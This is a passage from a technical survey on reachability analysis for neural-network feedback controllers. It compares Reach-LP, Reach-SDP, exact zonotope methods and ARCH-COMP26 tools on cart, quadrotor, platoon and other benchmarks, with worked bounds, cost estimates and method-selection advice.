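A box does not even need a solver. If its centre is x̊ and its half-widths are εₖ, each coordinate takes whichever end makes its term larger, so

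b = m·x̊ + Σₖ |mₖ| εₖ + n.

Harapanahalli and colleagues write the same sign rule for boxes in matrix form, by splitting B into its positive and negative entries.

This scheme handles sensor noise easily. CROWN computes its bounds over all measurements the network could receive, not just the true states. In the worst case, each noise component adds its maximum size times the absolute value of its coefficient in the chosen linear function.

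In their journal paper, Everett and colleagues append the clip to the network as two ReLU layers. They advise using α = 0 for both, because with α = 1 the upper bound on the control input could exceed the actuator's limit. The drawback of α = 0 is that where the second ReLU can switch between active and inactive, the upper bound is u_max at every state and doesn't show how the control varies.

### The one-neuron loop once more

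In the earlier example x⁺ = x − ½ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], the ReLU is the controller and B = −½. Since l = −1 and u = 1, the lines are αx and ½(1 + x).

For the upper face, a = 1 and a·B = −½. The sign is negative, so Reach-LP uses the lower line:

x⁺ ≤ x − ½αx = (1 − ½α)x ≤ 1 − ½α.

With α = 1 the bound is 0.5, which is exact. With α = 0 the bound is 1, as if the controller did not slow the state down at all.

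For the lower face, a = −1 and a·B = ½, so Reach-LP uses the upper line:

−x⁺ ≤ −x + ¼(1 + x) = ¼ − ¾x ≤ 1.

Hence x⁺ ≥ −1 for every slope α. The computed set is [−1, 0.5] or [−1, 1], depending on α. A common rule chooses the slope that leaves the smallest area between the two lines, which is α = 1 if u > −l and α = 0 if u < −l. In this example u = −l, so every slope leaves the same area and the rule doesn't determine α.

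Trying both end slopes, 0 and 1, is not always enough either. For the loop x⁺ = ¼x − ½ReLU(x) on the same interval, both give an upper bound of 0.25, while a slope of ½ gives the true maximum, 0.

Reach-SDP gets 0.5 in the first loop, and nobody has to choose a slope. The inequality y ≥ αz is a weighted average of y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, with weights 1 − α and α, and the SDP's multipliers η and ν set those weights. The solver therefore optimises the slope of every neuron, separately for each face.

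### Which relaxation is tighter

The earlier example of two identical neurons with the same input x between −1 and 1 is a stronger argument for the SDP. The pairwise slope constraint brings the SDP's bound on their difference almost to zero. CROWN treats each neuron separately, so it bounds the difference by the upper line of one minus the lower line of the other, ½(1 + x) − αx. The maximum of this expression is 1 if the slope α is 0 or 1, and no choice of α brings it below 0.5.

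But the SDP can also lose. If the first loop starts in [0, 1], the neuron is always on and the true range of x⁺ is [0, 0.5]. CROWN sees that l = 0, uses y = x, and Reach-LP returns the exact range. The constraints that Hu and colleagues print do not include the sign of the neuron's input, and the best lower bound they can certify is −1/48. Its proof is the identity

1/48 + x − ½y = ¾x(1 − x) + 3(xy − y²) + 3(y − ½x − 1/12)².

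An error of 0.02 is small, but it arises on a set where there is nothing to relax. Partitioning produces many such sets.

The remedy is to give the SDP the upper line of each neuron as an extra linear constraint,

u(z − l) − (u − l)y ≥ 0,

with its own nonnegative multiplier. For a neuron that is always on, use z − y ≥ 0 instead, and for one that is always off, −y ≥ 0. This adds one multiplier per neuron and no rows. It also guarantees that Reach-SDP is at least as tight as Reach-LP on any bounded polytope, given the same l and u. Every substitution in CROWN adds a nonnegative multiple of one of these linear constraints, or of y ≥ 0 or y ≥ z. The final linear program adds nonnegative multiples of the set's slacks, which follow from the slack products. The whole Reach-LP proof is thus one of the proofs the SDP solver can find.

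### The measurements on the cart

Everett, Habibi and How (2021) first published Reach-LP in a conference paper, *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, and the journal paper followed the same year. Both papers use the plant, MPC settings and number of samples from the cart experiment of Hu and colleagues, but a smaller network, with two hidden layers of five ReLUs each.

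The analysis covers five steps. To measure the error, Everett and colleagues simulate the loop from sampled initial states and draw the smallest box around the simulated states at the last step. The error is the area of the computed set divided by the area of that box, minus 1. An error of 0 means the areas are equal, and an error of 3 means the computed set has four times the area of the box.

| Method | Conference: time, error | Journal: time, error |
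|---|---|---|
| Reach-SDP | 20.31 s, 206 | 42.57 s, 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | 347.14 s, 19.35 | 670.26 s, 12 |
| Reach-LP | 0.63 s, 848 | 0.017 s, 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 cells | 9.87 s, 19.87 | 0.263 s, 34 |
| CROWN, network and plant separate | not tested | 0.023 s, 654,556 |
| Simulation-guided intervals, network and plant separate | not tested | 0.888 s, 70,218 |

The last two methods first compute the range of the network's output over the current set, then let every state receive any control input in that range. The first of these uses the same CROWN bounds as Reach-LP and takes about the same time, but its error is 400 times as large. It differs from Reach-LP only in dropping the link between a state and its own control input. For this loop, keeping that link matters far more than the choice between a linear and a semidefinite program.

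The errors are ratios of areas, which makes them look worse than they are. An error of 207 means that the computed box is about 14 times too wide on average, and an error of 1,590 means about 40 times. The true set is also tiny by the fifth step, because the controller brings all trajectories together near the origin. In the conference paper, Reach-SDP with an error of 206 still proved that the cart ends with position and velocity within 0.25 of zero. That goal region has an area of 0.25, so the simulated states must fit in a box of area 0.0012, about 0.035 on each side.

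In the conference paper, only unpartitioned Reach-LP failed this test. In the journal version, Everett and colleagues widened the goal to positions within 0.5 and wrote that Reach-LP and partitioned Reach-SDP pass. They probably meant partitioned Reach-LP, because unpartitioned Reach-SDP is tighter than unpartitioned Reach-LP and they don't mention it as passing.

### Checking the headline ratios

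According to the conference abstract, Reach-LP reduces conservatism tenfold in half the computation time. The table supports this, with an error of 19.87 in 9.87 seconds for partitioned Reach-LP and an error of 206 in 20.31 seconds for unpartitioned Reach-SDP. The table's caption swaps the two ratios, describing the result as ten times faster and twice as tight.

The journal version's abstract reports a fivefold reduction in conservatism in 150 times less computation time. The table gives slightly better values, a factor of 6 in the error and 162 in the time. According to the caption, plain Reach-LP is 4,000 times faster than Reach-SDP and 7 times looser. The times in the table give a speed-up of 42.57/0.017, or about 2,500, and rounding them cannot explain the gap. The table also puts the looseness closer to a factor of 8.

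Partitioning tightens the sets from both methods, but all the tightness ratios that favour Reach-LP compare Reach-LP on 16 cells with Reach-SDP on one. With 16 cells for both, Reach-LP is 35 times faster in the conference paper, at practically the same error. In the journal paper it is 2,500 times faster, but its sets have 2.7 times the area. Reach-LP still compares well, since it computes similar or somewhat looser sets in a tiny fraction of the time.

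Reach-SDP's error hardly changed between the two papers, so the network and its true reachable sets were probably the same, but Reach-LP's error nearly doubled. One possible cause is a change in how the control is clipped to its limits. In the conference version, Everett and colleagues capped the upper bound at u_max and raised the lower bound to u_min without relaxing any extra ReLUs, and their code stopped with an error message if a bound crossed the opposite limit. The journal version clips with ReLU layers, which work in every case but make the bounds looser.

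### How fair the test is to Reach-SDP

Everett and colleagues wrote their own version of Reach-SDP in Python, using the modelling package cvxpy and the solver Mosek. Hu and colleagues had used MATLAB and published no running times in their preprint, so there were no original times to check the new version against. The new version's running time doubled between Everett and colleagues' two papers, although the desktop processor used for the journal paper should be faster than the earlier laptop processor. Neither paper explains the increase.

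Reach-SDP's times are also surprisingly long for such small semidefinite programs. With the clip, the network has 12 ReLUs and the LMI has 15 rows. Five steps with four faces each make 20 programs, so each took about 2.1 seconds. A solver normally needs a small fraction of a second for a problem of this size. Most of the time probably went into assembling the problem in cvxpy, and a careful implementation could assemble it once and reuse it. In the comparison described earlier, Entesari and colleagues measured 2.01 seconds for Reach-SDP over five steps on the same plant. At that speed, Reach-SDP would still take over 100 times as long as Reach-LP, rather than 2,500 times.

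The shape of the sets matters at least as much. Everett and colleagues left out ellipsoids, and they describe the computed sets as rectangles, which suggests that they also used boxes for Reach-SDP rather than the eight directions that Hu and colleagues chose. Boxes suit the cart badly. In the earlier example near the origin, the recursive analysis returned the same box at every step, with positions within 0.2 and velocities within 0.09 of zero. After four steps, the smallest box around the true states extends only 0.015 in position and 0.019 in velocity. The computed box has 64 times that area, an error of 63, even though the analysis relaxed no neurons.

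Much of the 207 may therefore be shape error, which no treatment of the neurons can remove. A test with eight directions would have lowered the errors of both methods and made the SDP's gain on each face clearer. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that better face directions would help both methods. In a separate test, they ran Reach-LP with 4, 8 and 35 faces. The sets shrank as the number of faces rose, and the running time grew in proportion to that number.

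Entesari and Fazlyab saw the same limitation when they included Reach-LP in their six-step cart test. Reach-LP took 1.078 seconds with greedy partitioning and 5.95 seconds with uniform partitioning. Both runs were faster than their adaptive polytope method but produced considerably looser sets.

### Two reruns against exact sets

Zhang and Xu (2022) also ran both tools on the cart, but measured the errors against exact reachable sets instead of simulated ones. In *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, they used the code and network of Everett and colleagues over five steps. Their own method describes the exact set as a union of constrained zonotopes, each of which is the image of the part of a cube that satisfies a set of linear equations. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) repeats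 the comparison over two steps, starting from two separate boxes of initial states.

| Method | Five steps: time, error | Two steps: time, error |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-SDP | 56.03 s, 207 | 108.77 s, 0.79 |
| Reach-SDP, partitioned | 2,048.89 s, 11 | 5,222.91 s, 0.33 |
| Reach-LP | 0.031 s, 330 | 0.032 s, 3.34 |
| Reach-LP, partitioned | 0.891 s, 19 | 2.297 s, 0.23 |
| Constrained zonotopes, exact | 1.214 s, 0 | 0.312 s, 0 |
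| Hybrid zonotopes, exact | not tested | 0.146 s, 0 |

Zhang and Xu's five-step run confirms the error of 207 for Reach-SDP, but they used the same code, so it is not an independent check of the implementation. For plain Reach-LP they found an error of 330, compared with 848 and 1,590 in the earlier papers. Three runs on what appears to be the same network gave nearly identical errors for Reach-SDP and a fivefold spread for Reach-LP. Details such as the lower slopes and the clip may explain this spread. In the one-neuron loop, changing the slope alone doubled the upper bound. Anyone comparing a new method with Reach-LP should therefore state which slopes the code used.

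In the two-step run, partitioned Reach-LP was tighter than partitioned Reach-SDP. The example on [0, 1] suggests an explanation. In small cells, most neurons never switch. CROWN represents these neurons exactly, but an SDP without bounds on their inputs does not. Whether this explains the result depends on which constraints the code uses and how the two tools divided the set.

The exact methods took far less time than Reach-SDP in both runs, and less than partitioned Reach-LP in the second. Exact calculation is easy here because, with only ten hidden neurons and two state variables, few on-off patterns of the neurons occur. So a loop this small is a poor test of whether either relaxation is worth using.

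### Deeper networks, noise and 270 state variables

To test larger networks, Everett and colleagues trained controllers for the cart with one to ten hidden layers of five neurons each and averaged the times of five runs. Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds with ten layers, while Reach-LP took between 0.6 and 0.74 seconds at every depth. Both papers report these times, so the measurements predate the closed form for boxes.

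Everett and colleagues write that Reach-SDP's running time appears to grow exponentially with depth, but the size of the semidefinite program does not. Including the clip, the network with one hidden layer has 7 ReLUs and 21 pairwise multipliers, and the one with ten layers has 52 ReLUs and 1,326 pairwise multipliers. The number of pairs grows with the square of the depth, and interior-point solvers take polynomial time. The growth is still steep, and dropping pairs between distant layers would slow that growth.

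The closed form made Reach-LP more than ten times faster without changing its sets:

| Loop and number of cells | Linear programs | Closed form |
|---|---|---|
| Cart, 1 cell | 0.229 s | 0.017 s |
| Cart, 16 cells | 3.308 s | 0.265 s |
| Quadrotor, 1 cell | 2.375 s | 0.110 s |
| Quadrotor, 16 cells | 37.932 s | 1.738 s |

It requires the current set to be a box, or a ball in a similar norm. A user who wants the cart's sets to have diagonal faces has to solve linear programs after the first step, and loses most of this speed.

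For the quadrotor, Everett and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and added uniform noise of up to 0.001 to each measurement and up to 0.005 in the plant. Reach-LP computed boxes for 12 steps of 0.1 seconds each. This took 4.89 seconds in the conference paper and 0.11 seconds in the journal paper. In the plots, the boxes contain all the simulated states and remain small enough to be useful.

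Everett and colleagues present the noise guarantee as an advantage over Reach-SDP. It is an advantage only over the published version, because Reach-SDP can be extended to handle noise. Plant noise moves the faces of its sets outwards, and sensor noise can enter the SDP as extra variables with their own quadratic constraints. The discretisation is a bigger concern. Everett and colleagues use Euler's method, which omits the term 0.005 s(t) from each position. At the largest horizontal acceleration, this causes an error of 1.8 centimetres per step. The boxes therefore enclose the reachable states of the Euler model, but not necessarily those of the aircraft. Using the exact matrices would have avoided this error with no extra computation.

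The largest test uses a model of one component of the International Space Station, with 270 state variables and three control inputs. Reach-LP took 25.34 seconds on average. The published plot shows only two of the 270 variables, and no error value is given, so the test shows that Reach-LP is fast but not how tight its bounds are. Reach-SDP would need 540 semidefinite programs per step to compute a box for this model, each with at least 277 rows plus one for every hidden neuron. A single ellipsoid would involve 36,585 unknowns for its shape alone.

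Bounds of this kind have since become routine. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) treats both recursive and one-shot closed-loop reachability as a straightforward application of CROWN. Shen and Chou use CROWN on a GPU as the discrete-time baseline for their own tool. Their test has 128 initial sets, ten steps and a network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons. They report that their tool produced substantially tighter sets at comparable speed, and that splitting the input in parallel made its sets much smaller while taking only modestly more time.

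### When the SDP is worth the extra time

In the 42.57 seconds that Reach-SDP needed for the cart, Reach-LP could process about 2,500 cells, or a 50 by 50 grid. Reach-SDP is unlikely to beat that with two state variables. The quadrotor has six, so splitting each axis into four parts makes 4,096 cells, which take about seven and a half minutes at 0.110 seconds each. With twelve state variables, splitting each axis in two already makes 4,096 cells. Splitting each into four would make 16.8 million, which would take three weeks on one processor even if the time per cell stayed the same. At that point a tighter bound on each cell is worth the extra computation, provided the network is small enough for the SDP.

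The SDP helps only with activation error. A cheap way to find out whether it will help enough is to test a single face:

1. Run Reach-LP and find the face that crosses the limit, then the earlier step at which most of the excess first appeared as activation error.
2. Solve one semidefinite program for the worst face at that step, over the same R̄(t), with CROWN's upper lines as extra constraints.
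3. Compare the two offsets. If the SDP lowers the offset by much less than the activation error, running it on the remaining faces is unlikely to rescue the proof.
4. If the reduction is large, use the SDP for the faces and steps where it matters and keep the linear bounds elsewhere.

Mixing the methods is sound because both offsets are valid for the same face, so the next set can use the smaller one.

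The choice also depends on how much time is available. A robot that replans several times a second can use bounds that take 0.017 seconds to compute, but not bounds that take 42 seconds. An overnight run is acceptable when engineers certify a controller once before deployment, and solving a few hundred semidefinite programs may be easier to justify than retraining the network to gain a little more margin.

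## Choosing a method for larger networks and uncertain or nonlinear plants

A few hundred semidefinite programs can run overnight only if each takes a few minutes at most, and the time per program depends mainly on the number of neurons. Gates and colleagues ran Reach-SDP on platoons of one to five vehicles, treating each platoon as a single plant. Each vehicle was driven by a network with two hidden layers of 15 neurons. One vehicle took 4 seconds, two took 75 seconds, three took 9 minutes, four took an hour and five took more than 11 hours.

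### How the solver's time grows

An interior-point method, the standard kind of solver for semidefinite programs, usually needs a few dozen iterations whatever the size of the problem. The work per iteration is what grows. If the LMI has r rows and m unknowns (the multipliers and the offset), one iteration on dense matrices takes roughly

m r³ + m² r² + m³/3 operations.

At each iteration, the solver builds and solves a linear system with one equation per unknown. The m r³ term comes from multiplying each unknown's coefficient matrix by two other matrices of the same size. The solver then combines the products in pairs to compute the system's m² entries, which takes r² operations per entry. The m³/3 term comes from solving the system.

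*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the complexity of SDP-based network verification as O(n³) for n neurons. Reach-SDP in its full form scales worse because it has a multiplier for every pair of neurons. This makes m about n²/2 and r about n, so the two largest terms both grow as n⁶, and a network with twice as many neurons takes 64 times as long.

The platoon times fit this formula well overall. If the code includes every pair, going from two vehicles to five increases the LMI from 71 rows to 176, the unknowns from 2,215 to 13,216 and the faces from 12 to 30. The formula predicts that the time grows by a factor of 536, and Gates and colleagues measured 544. Some of that agreement is luck, because going from four vehicles to five multiplied the measured time by 11, while the formula predicts a factor of less than 5.

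If the times cover five steps, as in the rest of the experiment, one face took about 6 seconds with 96 ReLUs and 4.6 minutes with 160. At the same rate of growth, 320 ReLUs would take almost five hours per face. Full Reach-SDP therefore stops being practical between 100 and 200 ReLUs, unless only a few faces are needed.

### Making the semidefinite program cheaper

Dropping pairwise multipliers is the easiest saving, and it is always sound. For the quadrotor, with 70 ReLUs and 77 rows, the formula gives:

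| Pairs kept | ReLU multipliers | Operations per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,625 | 48 billion |
| Same layer only | 1,208 | 9.8 billion |
| None | 210 | 0.36 billion |

Solvers can reduce these operation counts by exploiting zeros in the matrices. The loss of tightness depends on the network, but a user can measure it on one face before deciding.

Once the pairs between different layers are gone, the LMI also becomes sparse. Each neuron's constraints involve only its own layer and the one before it, and the constraint for a polytope's face multiplies the state and the clip's output only by the constant 1, so the variables form a chain of layers, all linked to the constant. This pattern is chordal, meaning that every loop of four or more linked variables has a link between two that aren't adjacent in the loop. A matrix with this pattern has no positive eigenvalue exactly when it is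 a sum of smaller matrices that have none either, each covering two neighbouring layers and the constant, so replacing the large LMI with these small ones doesn't loosen the bound.

How much splitting the LMI into smaller blocks helps depends on the shape of the network. For the cart's controller, which has ten hidden layers of five neurons, it replaces a 55-row LMI with blocks of at most 11 rows and cuts the unknowns from 1,482 to 469, of which 213 link overlapping blocks. It barely helps with the quadrotor's two layers of 32 neurons, because the largest block still has 65 of the original 77 rows. An ellipsoid disrupts the sparsity pattern because its constraint links the clip's output back to the state, turning the chain into a ring. One-shot programs need the intermediate states as separate variables, or every step becomes linked to all the earlier ones.

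First-order solvers avoid the large linear system. They take many quick steps along gradients and can run on a GPU, but their answers are usually less accurate. Low-rank solvers reduce computation by writing the large unknown matrix as a product of thin ones. Chiu and colleagues report that even the best solvers with hardware acceleration remain too slow beyond about 10,000 neurons. This size is far above the limit for full Reach-SDP, so these solvers look promising for networks with several hundred neurons.

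An inaccurate answer needs the eigenvalue correction described earlier, which now has a noticeable effect. With R² = 50, an eigenvalue of 10⁻³ moves the face by 0.026. A low-rank solver works on the dual problem, whose approximate value is not itself a safe bound, so the user still has to recover multipliers and check the LMI.

### Bound propagation with one extra number per layer

SDP-CROWN takes the opposite route. It keeps the fast linear bounds of CROWN and uses a semidefinite relaxation only to improve their constants.

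Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ of two ReLUs lie in a disc of radius 1 around the origin. CROWN considers each neuron separately, so it has to allow every point of the square around the disc. Its two upper lines add up to

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1.

ReLU(x) equals ½x + ½|x|, so the constant only has to bound ½(|x₁| + |x₂|). On the unit disc this is at most ½√2, or about 0.71. It reaches 1 only at the corners of the square, which lie outside the disc. With n neurons, the same argument gives a constant of ½√n for the unit ball centred at the origin, instead of n/2 for the cube.

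Chiu and colleagues generalise this to any centre x̂, radius ρ and output weights c. For every slope vector g and every λ > 0, all x in the ball satisfy

c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x − ½[λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ],

where φᵢ is the smallest of cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ and 0. The formula comes from the dual of a semidefinite program that they simplified by hand, so nobody has to solve an SDP at run time. The program only tunes one λ per layer along with CROWN's slopes.

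The method was tested on image classifiers. The table shows the share of 200 images for which each method proved that no perturbation up to a given Euclidean length changes a correct label, with the average time per image. α-CROWN is CROWN with optimised slopes. The upper limit on the share comes from searching for perturbations that change the label.

| Method | Small digit classifier | Classifier with 65,000 neurons |
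|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 1.5%, 1.2 s | 2.5%, 47 s |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5%, 2.5 s | 63.5%, 73 s |
| Full SDP, low-rank solver | 53%, 18 min | too slow |
| Upper limit | 54% | 72.5% |

SDP-CROWN's gain over α-CROWN is very large for the extra time it takes. The claim that it comes close to full SDP methods is harder to support, because on the only network where both ran, SDP-CROWN proved 32.5 percent and the full SDP method proved 53 percent. Chiu and colleagues also trained the classifiers so that their outputs change slowly as the input changes, which makes them easy to verify by simpler methods. On the large network, just multiplying the norms of the layers' weight matrices proved 47.5 percent.

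None of these tests includes a plant in the loop. In a feedback loop, the method should help most when the current set is an ellipsoid, and the formula can be extended to that case. It should help less when the set is a box, because CROWN treats each neuron separately, which already suits boxes. The method would be a natural way to extend the quadrotor's ellipsoidal analysis to a much larger controller, but this would need testing.

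### Splitting a multi-agent system

Gates and colleagues did test their saving in a feedback loop. They use the fact that in many large systems, each part reacts to only a few others. Agent i, which may be a vehicle or a region of a power grid, moves according to

xᵢ(t+1) = Aᵢᵢ xᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + Bᵢ uᵢ(t) + wᵢ(t),

where the sum covers its neighbours and wᵢ is a known external input. The controller has one network per neighbour, which takes in the states of both agents. It adds the networks' outputs and clips the total.

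To compute the next set of agent i, they proceed as follows:

1. Stack its state and those of its neighbours in one vector.
2. Combine the networks into a single one. The first layer copies the agent's own state to each of the original networks, the middle layers keep them separate, and the last layer adds their outputs.
3. Describe the current set as the box formed by the boxes of the agent and its neighbours, with one multiplier per coordinate.
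4. Solve the usual program for each face of the agent's own next box.

The LMI stays the same except that the plant matrix is no longer square, because it maps the states of several agents to the next state of one. The computations for all agents can run in parallel within a time step, but each needs its neighbours' new boxes before the next step can begin.

Each vehicle's program has 39 rows regardless of the platoon's length, compared with 176 for five vehicles analysed together. Analysing five vehicles separately took 20.8 seconds instead of 41,025, almost 2,000 times faster, and gave the same bounds. The bounds should be the same with boxes, because a joint box is the product of the individual boxes. It holds no information about how the agents' states are related, so agents that don't affect vehicle i can't tighten its bounds.

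The split would lose information if the joint analysis used faces that link several agents, such as a limit on the difference between two vehicles' speeds. In the platoon, each vehicle's state consists of its speed, its acceleration and the error in its distance to the vehicle in front, so its own box directly bounds the most important relation between vehicles, the gap.

In the main test, nine vehicles start at about 20 m/s and the reference speed drops by 2 m/s. Gates and colleagues plot the sets for the first three vehicles over five steps of 0.1 seconds, alongside simulated runs. The change travels back one vehicle per step, so it doesn't reach vehicles 6 to 9 before the analysis ends. The test shows that the computation scales, but a collision check would need a much longer horizon. Over that horizon, it could matter that the boxes don't capture how the vehicles' states are related.

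The power network has four generation areas in a row. Each area's state consists of deviations in rotor angle, frequency, mechanical power and steam valve position. Each neural network has two hidden layers of ten neurons. The load changes by −0.15 in every area, and the analysis covers three steps of one second. The two middle areas have two neighbours each, so their programs have 55 rows. The programs for the end areas have 31 rows, and a joint program for all four areas would have 145. Gates and colleagues again show plots but do not report running times or a measure of conservatism for this example.

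This approach works only when each area has few neighbours. If one area were connected to 20 others, its combined network would have 400 hidden neurons and its semidefinite program would again be too large. A central controller that reads every state has the same problem.

### Uncertain plant matrices

The same method can handle plant matrices that are not known exactly. Suppose A is some weighted average of known matrices A¹, …, A^C, and B is some weighted average of known matrices B¹, …, B^D. Gates and colleagues impose one LMI for each pair (Aⁱ, Bʲ), all with the same multipliers and the same offset b. Since the LMI depends affinely on A and on B, averaging the C × D inequalities with the right weights gives the LMI for any such A and B.

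The extreme pairs do not need to share multipliers. As with the pendulum's LPV model, solving a separate program for each pair and keeping the largest offset is enough. Each program then has its own multipliers, which makes the bound at least as tight, and the programs are smaller and can run in parallel.

The extreme matrices should come from physical parameters. In the platoon test, Gates and colleagues scale all of A and B by up to 1 percent in either direction. This scaling also changes the coefficient in A that carries a vehicle's speed over to the next step, which should be 1. A 1 percent change in that coefficient makes a vehicle at 20 m/s gain or lose 0.2 m/s in a tenth of a second without any action by its engine. The initial speeds span only 0.1 m/s, so this artificial effect dominates the sets after one step. Varying the engine time constant instead would have left the coefficient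 at 1.

### Exact sets when few neurons are undecided

For a linear plant and a small ReLU network, an exact method may be faster than any relaxation, as the tests on the cart showed. A hybrid zonotope contains all points

c + G ξ + H β, with E ξ + F β = d,

where the entries of ξ lie between −1 and 1 and each entry of β is either −1 or 1. For each fixed β this is a polytope, so one hybrid zonotope can describe a union of exponentially many polytopes compactly. Linear maps and intersections keep the form.

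The computation grows with the number of undecided neurons, those that are on for some states in the set and off for others. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) count four continuous variables, one binary variable and three equations for each undecided neuron. These accumulate over the horizon. If 20 neurons are undecided at each step, ten steps produce 200 binary variables, and checking whether the set intersects an obstacle means solving a mixed-integer program with all of them.

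Zhang and Xu extend the method to recurrent networks, which Reach-SDP does not cover. A recurrent network has a memory, so its output also depends on earlier inputs. Computing separate sets for the memory and the new input would allow combinations that never occur. Zhang and Xu avoid this by writing both in terms of the same variables ξ and β, so that each point of the combined set belongs to a single initial state.

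They also let the user limit the number of binary variables. Before building the sets, the algorithm computes bounds l and u on every neuron's input and ranks the undecided neurons by −lu/2, the area of the triangle that encloses the neuron's graph. It represents the neurons with the largest triangles exactly and replaces the graphs of the others with their triangles. Raising the limit never enlarges the set, and a high enough limit makes it exact. The ranking measures only the error at each neuron, so the algorithm may use binary variables on neurons that hardly affect the face that fails.

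Zhang and Xu's example has two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables and two control forces. Only nine neurons are undecided by the last of five time steps, so an exact analysis is easy. Zhang and Xu don't report running times. They replace the plant with a trained recurrent network with four units, so the sets enclose that network's trajectories. Proving anything about the carts would require a bound on the difference between the network and the plant, like the bound on the remainder in a linearisation.

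### Nonlinear plants

When the remainder from linearising a plant is too large, a method that represents the nonlinearity directly is a better choice than Reach-SDP.

A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the initial state, plus an interval that covers the error. For the pendulum with |θ| ≤ 0.3, adding the cubic term to the linear model of sin θ reduces the largest error from 0.0045 to 0.00002. The polynomial also records how the current state depends on the initial state, information that a sequence of boxes loses at every step. However, the number of polynomial terms grows quickly with the degree and the number of state variables, and the user has to choose the degree and often split the initial set.

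Polynomial zonotopes are the images of a cube under polynomials. They can be curved and non-convex, and many operations on them take only polynomial time. The MATLAB tool CORA uses them for the network and combines them with its reachability methods for nonlinear plants.

Interval methods are simpler and faster. In continuous time, they track the lower and upper ends of each coordinate with a single differential equation that has twice as many variables as the plant. Each end moves at the most extreme rate that the plant and controller allow on that side of the box. One simulation of this system encloses all trajectories. The resulting boxes can be loose because they don't capture dependencies between coordinates, although the tool immrax can also propagate other polytopes.

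There are fewer methods to choose from for nonlinear plants in discrete time. Akinwande and colleagues note that many propagation tools either don't support loops with these plants or reuse CORA's core algorithm. Their own mixed-integer tool, OvertPoly, is an alternative.

If the forward sets become too large before the end of the horizon, part of the analysis can run backwards from the goal. *FABRIC* combines the two directions for nonlinear plants. Akinwande and colleagues distinguish two kinds of backward set. The backward set of the avoid set must contain every state that can reach the avoid set under some disturbance, so an over-approximation is safe. The backward set of the goal may contain only states that reach the goal under every disturbance, so it needs an under-approximation. If the forward set at step k lies inside the goal's backward set for that step, the loop reaches the goal,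 and neither analysis has to cover the whole horizon.

### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of verification tools on shared problems, with one category for neural network control systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools (CORA, immrax, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach) ran on the same hardware with 12 benchmarks. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, while CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with CROWN's linear bounds. No tool based on semidefinite programming took part.

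The table gives the time each tool took to prove the property. "Not proved" means the tool ran without a conclusive result, and a dash means the tool has no entry.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 6 states | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.12 s | 0.49 s |
| Unicycle, 4 states | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | – | 7.1 s |
| Double pendulum, 4 states, less robust controller | not proved | 67 s | – | 825 s |
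| Robot navigation, 4 states, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | – | not proved |
| Robot navigation, 4 states, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor, 12 states | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking, 4 states | not proved | – | – | not proved |

No tool is best for every problem. CORA proved the quadrotor property in half a minute, while CROWN-Reach had to divide the initial set into 1,024 cells, and JuliaReach succeeded only with an initial set a hundredth as wide in each direction. On the double pendulum, CORA was the only one of the three to fail. Trying two or three tools is therefore more sensible than tuning one for days.

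The two navigation rows differ only in how the controller was trained. The robust version was trained on sets of states instead of single points, and CORA's time fell by a factor of 180. If retraining is allowed, it may help more than switching to any other tool.

The immrax results need separate treatment because immrax models the network as updating the control continuously. The other tools hold each control value until the next sample, as a digital controller does. This difference can change the result, as it did on a single pendulum, where the other three tools proved the property but immrax found that the controller violates it under continuous feedback. For immrax on another benchmark, attitude control, the results table marks the property as violated, but the text describes it as verified.

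Most of the plants are too nonlinear for Reach-SDP, but two would suit it. One is the cruise control model, which is linear except for a small air-drag term. Its controller has 100 neurons, and a five-second run takes 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. A box with 12 faces would need one semidefinite program per face at each step, or 600 in total. At the speed of the joint platoon runs, each program would take about 8 seconds, and all 600 would take about 80 minutes. All four competition tools finished in under four seconds.

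Spacecraft docking has a linear plant, which suits Reach-SDP, but its controller has 512 hidden tanh neurons, and the pairwise multipliers alone would require a linear system that takes 137 gigabytes to store. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of this benchmark to its nonlinear speed limit, which rises with the distance from the target. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's sets grew out of control over the 40 seconds regardless of it. The safety margin is also very small, since at the worst corner of the initial set the spacecraft moves at 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s. An SDP without pairwise multipliers might be worth trying, perhaps after splitting the range of initial velocities.

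### Which method to try first

The limits in this table are rough estimates based on the measurements above and in the earlier comparisons. "Neurons" means all hidden neurons in one program, including those of neighbouring agents' networks where they affect the control input.

| Plant | States | Network | Horizon | Time available | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 to 4 | a few dozen undecided ReLUs over the whole horizon | up to 10 steps | seconds to minutes | Hybrid zonotopes, which are exact |
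| Linear | 2 to 4 | up to thousands of neurons | tens of steps | seconds to minutes | Reach-LP on a grid of cells |
| Linear | 5 to 12 | up to about 100 neurons | about 10 steps | hours | Reach-LP, then Reach-SDP for the faces that fail |
| Linear | 5 to 12 | many layers of up to 10 neurons | about 10 steps | hours | Reach-SDP with same-layer pairs and a chordal split |
| Linear | hundreds | up to thousands of neurons | about 10 steps | minutes | Reach-LP without splitting |
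| Linear, many agents with few neighbours | up to about 12 per program | up to about 100 neurons per program | about 10 steps | minutes to hours | One set of SDPs per agent |
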